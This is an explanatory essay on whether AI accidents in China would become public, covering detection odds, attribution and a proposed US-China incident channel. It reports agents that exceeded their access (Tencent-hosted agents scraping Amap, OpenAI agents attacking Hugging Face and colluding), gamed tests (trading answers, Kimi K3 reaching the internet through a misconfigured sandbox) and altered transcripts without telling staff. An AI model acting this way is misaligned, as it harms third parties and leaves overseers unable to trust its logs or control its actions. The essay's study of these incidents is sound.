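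There is no documented case of a Chinese developer concealing a serious AI accident. The argument that one would do so rests mainly on precedent. In the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, discusses how a major incident would affect Beijing's support for open models. According to the episode's summary, the government's handling of Covid-19 suggests that Beijing "would shut the door rather than share what happened". In Wuhan, officials shared information with each other before they shared it with the public, and the AI reporting rules would produce the same order. But Covid-19 was already killing people when officials played it down. A contained laboratory incident would put less pressure on them, and developers have already published accounts of several.

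Outsiders can also wrongly conclude that an AI accident has happened. According to Colville in *Closing in on Mythos 5*, researchers found Qwen models contacting Alibaba's servers without permission, but follow-up work suggests that this was probably unintentional.

The absence of reported accidents is reassuring only if the public usually hears about them. An observer who starts with a 30% estimate that a Chinese developer had a serious accident this year should, after hearing of none, lower it to about 8% if the public hears of 80% of such accidents, but only to about 26% if it hears of 20%. Nobody knows what share of accidents in China becomes public, but the lack of a public duty to report, the shortage of whistleblowers and the limits on publishing software flaws suggest that it is lower than in the United States. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote about the 2024 commitments,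 told Reuters that nobody outside knows whether China has had an incident like OpenAI's.

Outside testing could become harder too. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that on 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls requiring a licence to send frontier models abroad. The draft would cover any model with at least two trillion weights, any trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, and any in the top ten of a recognised ranking. If officials refused licences, foreign researchers would no longer be able to examine the most capable Chinese models.

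The draft would also ban exports of AI with a high success rate at escaping sandboxes or copying itself, unless the technology was already public. A developer hoping to sell its model abroad would therefore have a commercial reason not to disclose test results showing that the model often escaped. A single accident, however, would not prove a high success rate.

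## How could outsiders learn of a hidden AI accident?

In October 2026 a group of volunteers reported that AI agents on the servers of Tencent, China's largest technology company, had spent days trying to extract data from a rival's map service. The volunteers found the agents' requests in a website's public records and had no source inside the company. Tencent acknowledged the activity two days after the group's full report.

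Many AI accidents would leave no evidence outside the project. An agent that reaches outside systems leaves requests, logins or messages on other people's computers, but if it goes wrong inside a closed network, the evidence stays in the operator's own logs, unless the agent breaks something outsiders depend on. An alarming test result may exist only in a file and in the memories of the people who ran the test.

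### The Tencent agents

The agents were answering questions about places in China, such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. They looked for the answers on Amap, Alibaba's map service, and sent requests through urlquery.net, a public service that checks web pages for security threats. In *We found a Chinese fleet*, Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026) counted more than 2,600 attempts to get data from Amap between 28 September and 8 October. A Reuters report in The Indian Express, *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour*, puts the number at 2,818. Most attempts failed, and the researchers found no evidence that the agents had breached Amap's main safeguards or coordinated with one another.

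The researchers belong to Swarmchasers, a loose group of volunteers who look for stray AI agents. The scanning service keeps public reports of the pages it opens, and the agents had generated at least 2,372 of these reports by 4 October. The volunteers came across the activity at a hackathon nearly a week after it began, according to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026).

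It was harder to identify who was running the agents. The volunteers traced the traffic to Tencent Cloud servers in Hong Kong, but cloud companies rent out their servers, so this alone didn't show that Tencent was responsible. They also found that the agents' sandbox was consistent with the infrastructure of Hunyuan, Tencent's AI unit, and that their calendars suggested an East Asian time zone. Some agents identified themselves as Claude, but the researchers thought this was probably a mistake.

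The researchers also questioned the agents directly. After they published a preliminary report on 4 October, a message in one of the places where the agents stored results suggested that the agents had become aware of it. The researchers then added text to the report, invisible to human readers, that invited agents to send them requests, and they exchanged messages with several. One agent replied that it was running in a restricted Tencent sandbox, but declined to give technical details for security reasons. Its reply fitted the other evidence, but an agent's account of its operator is weak evidence, since similar agents had apparently got their own names wrong.

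The full report came out on 14 October. Two days later Hunyuan said on X that it had been using the agents to evaluate third-party models and that some had shown "unintended web-browsing behavior". It said the activity had not come from its own models, that it had found no deliberate targeting, and that it was tightening network controls and monitoring. If this is correct, the volunteers had identified the right operator, but someone else had built the models. According to Reuters, this was apparently the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged an incident of rogue agents.

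The first public report came six days after the activity began, and Tencent's admission came after 18 days. It is unclear whether Tencent was hiding anything before then, since it may not have noticed the agents until the volunteers did. But TechRadar notes that the agents continued for four days after the preliminary report and that Tencent has not explained why. Alibaba declined to comment, so outsiders can't tell whether it had noticed the requests and kept quiet. China's cabinet called for stronger assessment of AI risks the day Tencent responded, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI代理被指首现“失控”行为 官方提守牢AI安全底线*, though the timing may be a coincidence.

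### How outsiders found OpenAI's agents

The attack on Hugging Face became public because the victim reported it. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August technical report. None of the agents had told OpenAI's staff about the attack. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that investigators found only a handful of the roughly 1,200 agents had considered doing so. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later wrote that he sometimes wonders what would have happened if his company had not disclosed the attack, according to Thorbecke's *Rogue Chinese AI really wants to go to the zoo*.

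Outsiders could see the break-in but not how the agents had coordinated it, much as the fallout at Forsmark showed that a reactor had failed but not why. OpenAI and investigators from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, revealed this only in late August. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They had also altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined. An operator's own logs may therefore be an unreliable record of an accident, even for inspectors with full access.

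If those agents had cheated on their test together without attacking anyone, outsiders would have had little to find. In that respect, much of the episode resembled an accident on a closed network. The public learned of the cheating only because the agents also damaged someone else's property.

A different group of agents left messages on public websites. In early September Reuters reported that thousands of agents, probably OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers to a timed test. Within hours Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, was sharing sites that the report had missed. He had given the report's data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases that the other agents used.

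Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that Swarmchasers had soon listed at least 14 sites with likely agent activity, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most held only a handful of posts, and many of the finds lacked independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually couldn't tell which company was running them. At that point OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

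### How likely is somebody to notice?

A simple model shows why the number of outside contacts matters. Suppose each contact has the same small chance, p, of being noticed by an outsider, and that the contacts are independent. If the agents make n contacts, the chance that somebody notices at least one is:

D = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, the probability that somebody notices at least one of 2,600 contacts is 0.93. If there are no contacts, the probability is 0 whatever p is. Nobody has measured p, so the table also gives results for a p of 0.01%.

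| Outside contacts | Chance of notice if p is 0.1% | Chance of notice if p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% | 1% |
| 2,600 | 93% | 23% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

The contacts in the Tencent case were not independent, because the agents sent many of their requests through one website, where anyone who looked in the right place could see hundreds at once. If nobody looked, more requests would have made no difference. If there is only an even chance that a suitable person ever examines the records, the chance of discovery can't exceed 50%, however many requests the agents send. For 2,600 requests, it falls from 93% to 46%.

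The report on the German wiki helped volunteers find other sites by showing them what to search for. But publishing a discovery can also make later ones harder, because an operator who reads about it may tighten controls and the agents may change their behaviour. The Tencent agents seemed to be aware of the preliminary report, which suggests that researchers who publish early may disturb what they are studying.

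Even after somebody notices the agents, the public may learn nothing, because somebody must still work out who was running them and publish the finding. If attribution succeeds half the time and publication follows in 80% of those cases, a 93% chance that somebody notices the agents becomes a 37% chance that the public hears who was responsible. Publication may be less likely in China, where a company that suffers a serious breach must tell the regulator but not the public. Rowan Howard-Jones, who co-led the Tencent investigation, wants companies to agree on a common set of facts to disclose after incidents, which would also help researchers identify who was responsible.

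Better security reduces the number of outsiders who could detect an accident directly. No outsider could directly detect a failure that stays inside a project cut off from the internet, or an alarming test result. Outsiders would have to learn of these from staff, inspectors or spies.

### What published model weights add

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, so outsiders could test the model. The next month Frontier Security, an American research firm, used software from Britain's AI Security Institute to test how well the model could defend computers. The firm meant to cut the model off from the internet, but a mistake in setting up the sandbox let the model send requests out. Kimi K3 looked up the answers online instead of solving the problems itself, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*.

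The model exploited no unknown software flaw and hacked no outside system, although early headlines made this sound like a break-out from a British government test. Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, called its behaviour "specification gaming", which is much the same as reward hacking. The test is therefore better evidence that the model will cheat when it can than that it can escape a properly closed sandbox. Business Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox* reports a warning from Frontier's researchers that other capable models with similar access could probably do the same.

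Frontier didn't need Moonshot's cooperation to run the test or publish the result. Moonshot made no immediate comment, but this mattered less than it would have with a closed model, because any laboratory with enough computers could repeat the test with the sandbox set up correctly. The American models that had escaped in previous weeks were either unreleased or running with weaker safeguards than usual, so outsiders depended much more on what the companies and their victims disclosed.

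A published model's weights contain no record of what earlier versions did during training. If the finished model cheats on tests, earlier versions probably did too, but this doesn't show that any of them reached an outside system. A developer might also respond to a hidden accident by training the model not to repeat it, which would make the published model look better behaved.

Open weights can also make a stray agent harder to trace, because anyone can run the model. Even if the volunteers had proved that the agents on Tencent's servers used a particular open model, they would not have known who was operating them.

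### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments could also tell each other about accidents. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. He kept export controls on computer chips out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five days later, during the Chinese leader Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced that the two countries had agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese government's confirmation, which uses almost the same words but refers to AI where the American text uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence".

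The White House did not say what would count as an incident for the US-China incident channel (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It was also unclear what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that talks with other countries must not "drift toward global governance", so the administration is unlikely to accept a channel with inspectors or binding duties.

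Bessent gave more detail on 10 November. He said the two sides would alert each other directly to serious incidents and exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) noted that he did not say when the channel would start or how officials would handle alerts.

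Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no progress on the incident channel. China's own account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. There is no public evidence that either government has used the channel, though a confidential alert might not leave any. The two leaders are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

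### Which accidents would qualify?

Experts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's, and a model that deceived its testers in a sealed laboratory would meet neither.

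An undated proposal, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, offers exact figures. Each government would report within 48 hours if an AI system:

- killed or seriously harmed more than one person;
- caused economic losses of more than $200,000;
- seriously breached or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour.

Triolo points out that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. China already has such a system for cybersecurity, but its lowest threshold for direct economic loss is about $700,000. A company would not have to tell Beijing about an AI accident that cost $300,000 and met none of the other Chinese thresholds, even though Beijing would be expected to tell Washington about it. The gap is larger in the United States, where national reporting standards were still in preparation in November.

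### When would a government use it?

A government deciding whether to report its own accident has to weigh the cost of reporting, R, against the cost of being caught hiding it, C. Reporting might reveal a secret project or a weakness in its models. If it stays silent and the rival traces the accident, the rival may mistake it for a deliberate attack. Let q be the chance that the rival would trace it unaided, and B the benefit of helping the rival protect itself from a danger that could spread. The government gains from reporting if:

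R < qC + B

Suppose R is a tenth of C, and B is zero. Reporting then makes sense whenever q is above 10%. It could easily be that high when agents have made thousands of contacts with a rival's computers, but it would not be for a failure in a sealed laboratory. The channel would therefore tend to carry news that was likely to come out anyway. It could still be valuable, since a hospital under attack would benefit from a warning a few hours earlier.

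For an alarming test result, q is close to zero, so the outcome depends almost entirely on B. A government might warn its rival if it believed the rival was about to build a similar model and that an accident there would harm both countries. It would be less likely to do so if it thought the finding gave it a lead or hoped the rival's project would fail.

The proposal with the 48-hour deadline would make reports voluntary, confidential and free of penalties, which would lower R. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. But confidentiality would keep news of an accident from the public.

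Warning another country about an accident detected there raises the disclosure dilemma, even when the warning is private. A private warning keeps the intelligence source out of the newspapers, but it goes straight to the rival government, which is best able to find the source and close it off. If American intelligence had been watching the Tencent agents, officials could have avoided this problem by citing the scanning service's public records.

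The rival also has to believe the warning. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. The day after the meeting, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Chinese officials who received an American warning about a Chinese model might suspect that Washington wanted an excuse for more restrictions.

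A government would find it easier to use the channel when foreign AI agents had broken into computers in its own country. It would have the victims' logs, and it could ask whether the agents belonged to a company in the other country without accusing anyone of an attack. The other government might not know. OpenAI didn't realise that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until after Hugging Face had announced the breach, so a government could first learn of an accident in its own country when another government asked about it.
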